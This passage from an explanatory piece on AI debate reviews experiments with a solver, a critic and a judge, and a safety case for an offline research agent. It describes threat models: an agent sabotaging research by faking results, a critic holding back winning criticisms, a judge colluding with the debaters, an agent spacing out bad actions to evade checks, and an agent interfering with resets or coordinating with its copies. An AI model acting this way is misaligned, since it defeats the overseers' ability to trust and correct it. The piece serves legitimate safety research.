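With 50 solutions and *n* = 1, each has a 2% chance of being chosen. With *n* = 10, the best one has an 18% chance and the top five together have a 65% chance, so raising *n* acts like stronger training. The researchers could do the same for Bob, who picks the critique that hurts Alice's score most, and set *n* separately for each player.

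On programming problems, optimising Alice against the judge alone raised her win rate but lowered her accuracy. Adding a critic, Bob, prevented this, but choosing his best critiques instead of his typical ones made no detectable difference to Alice's accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. Arcadia Alignment calls the question unresolved because the main results cover only 28 problems and the estimates become noisier as the pressure on Bob increases.

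Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs. Debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. One possible reason is that picking from 50 solutions can only find ones the model would already write, while a model in real training can discover a new way past a fixed critic and then use it on every question. A critic that keeps learning might learn to detect it. Both results could be right if a fixed critic works for a while but fails under heavier training. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same problems.

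The evidence on replies from Alice is a little easier to reconcile, because longer debates may mainly help judges that can't work through the problem themselves. Elasky and colleagues found that speeches after the first critique made no difference to the verdicts. In Arcadia Alignment's test, a reply to the critique raised accuracy on programming and logic puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The judge in that test had to answer in a single word without reasoning first, and the judge that benefited from replies in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could do little reasoning either.

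### What good training scores leave unproved

A developer who wanted to rely on a system trained this way would need to show more than rising accuracy. Buhl and colleagues sketch what such an argument would look like in the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

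1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

A flat training curve is weak evidence for the first claim. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, accuracy levelled off below what the same model reached with known answers, so a plateau can come well before the debaters reach the best play. The curve would also look flat whether Bob had nothing left to learn or was deliberately avoiding certain winning criticisms.

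Buhl and colleagues therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob to see whether her reward falls. If it hardly changes, there were probably few strong criticisms left to find, though a Bob that was holding back could keep doing so during the extra training. Another idea is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use them to estimate how much better the debaters could be playing. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they expect a solution to require new methods for examining the inside of a model.

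The second claim depends on the judge. Random errors should average out over many debates, but the debaters learn to exploit systematic ones. A model that imitates human judges can err because the people are mistaken or because it imitates them badly. Developers can measure both kinds of error in mathematics, where they know the answers, but the measurements may not hold for research questions whose answers they don't know. A stable MCC has the same limitation, because calculating it requires correct answers. Buhl and colleagues also consider that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They would try to rule this out by showing that the judge isn't capable of it.

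For the third claim, they propose to keep training the agent while it works, using debates to check each of its actions and updating the model at regular intervals. The finished paper would go through several more debates, and the company would use it only if it passed them all. If each debate had an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, all five debates in a series would miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if the flaw exploits a consistent weakness in the judge, the chances are not independent, and the flaw could pass all five debates as easily as one.

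The fourth claim needs an estimate of how many bad actions the agent would have to take to do serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session, 0.1% of them are bad, and serious harm requires ten bad actions in a session. If the bad actions are independent, ten or more will occur in about one session in ten million. But the average would be the same if the agent took ten bad actions in every tenth session and none in the others. An agent that wanted to do harm would have good reason to concentrate its bad actions in this way.

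Buhl and colleagues rely on the continued training to limit the bad actions the agent can get away with, and on the resets to stop it from building up a plan over several sessions. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Continued training also doesn't protect against cases where a single action could cause a disaster, because the correction would come too late. For those cases they suggest debating several candidate actions before the system takes any of them, but they consider this only a partial solution.
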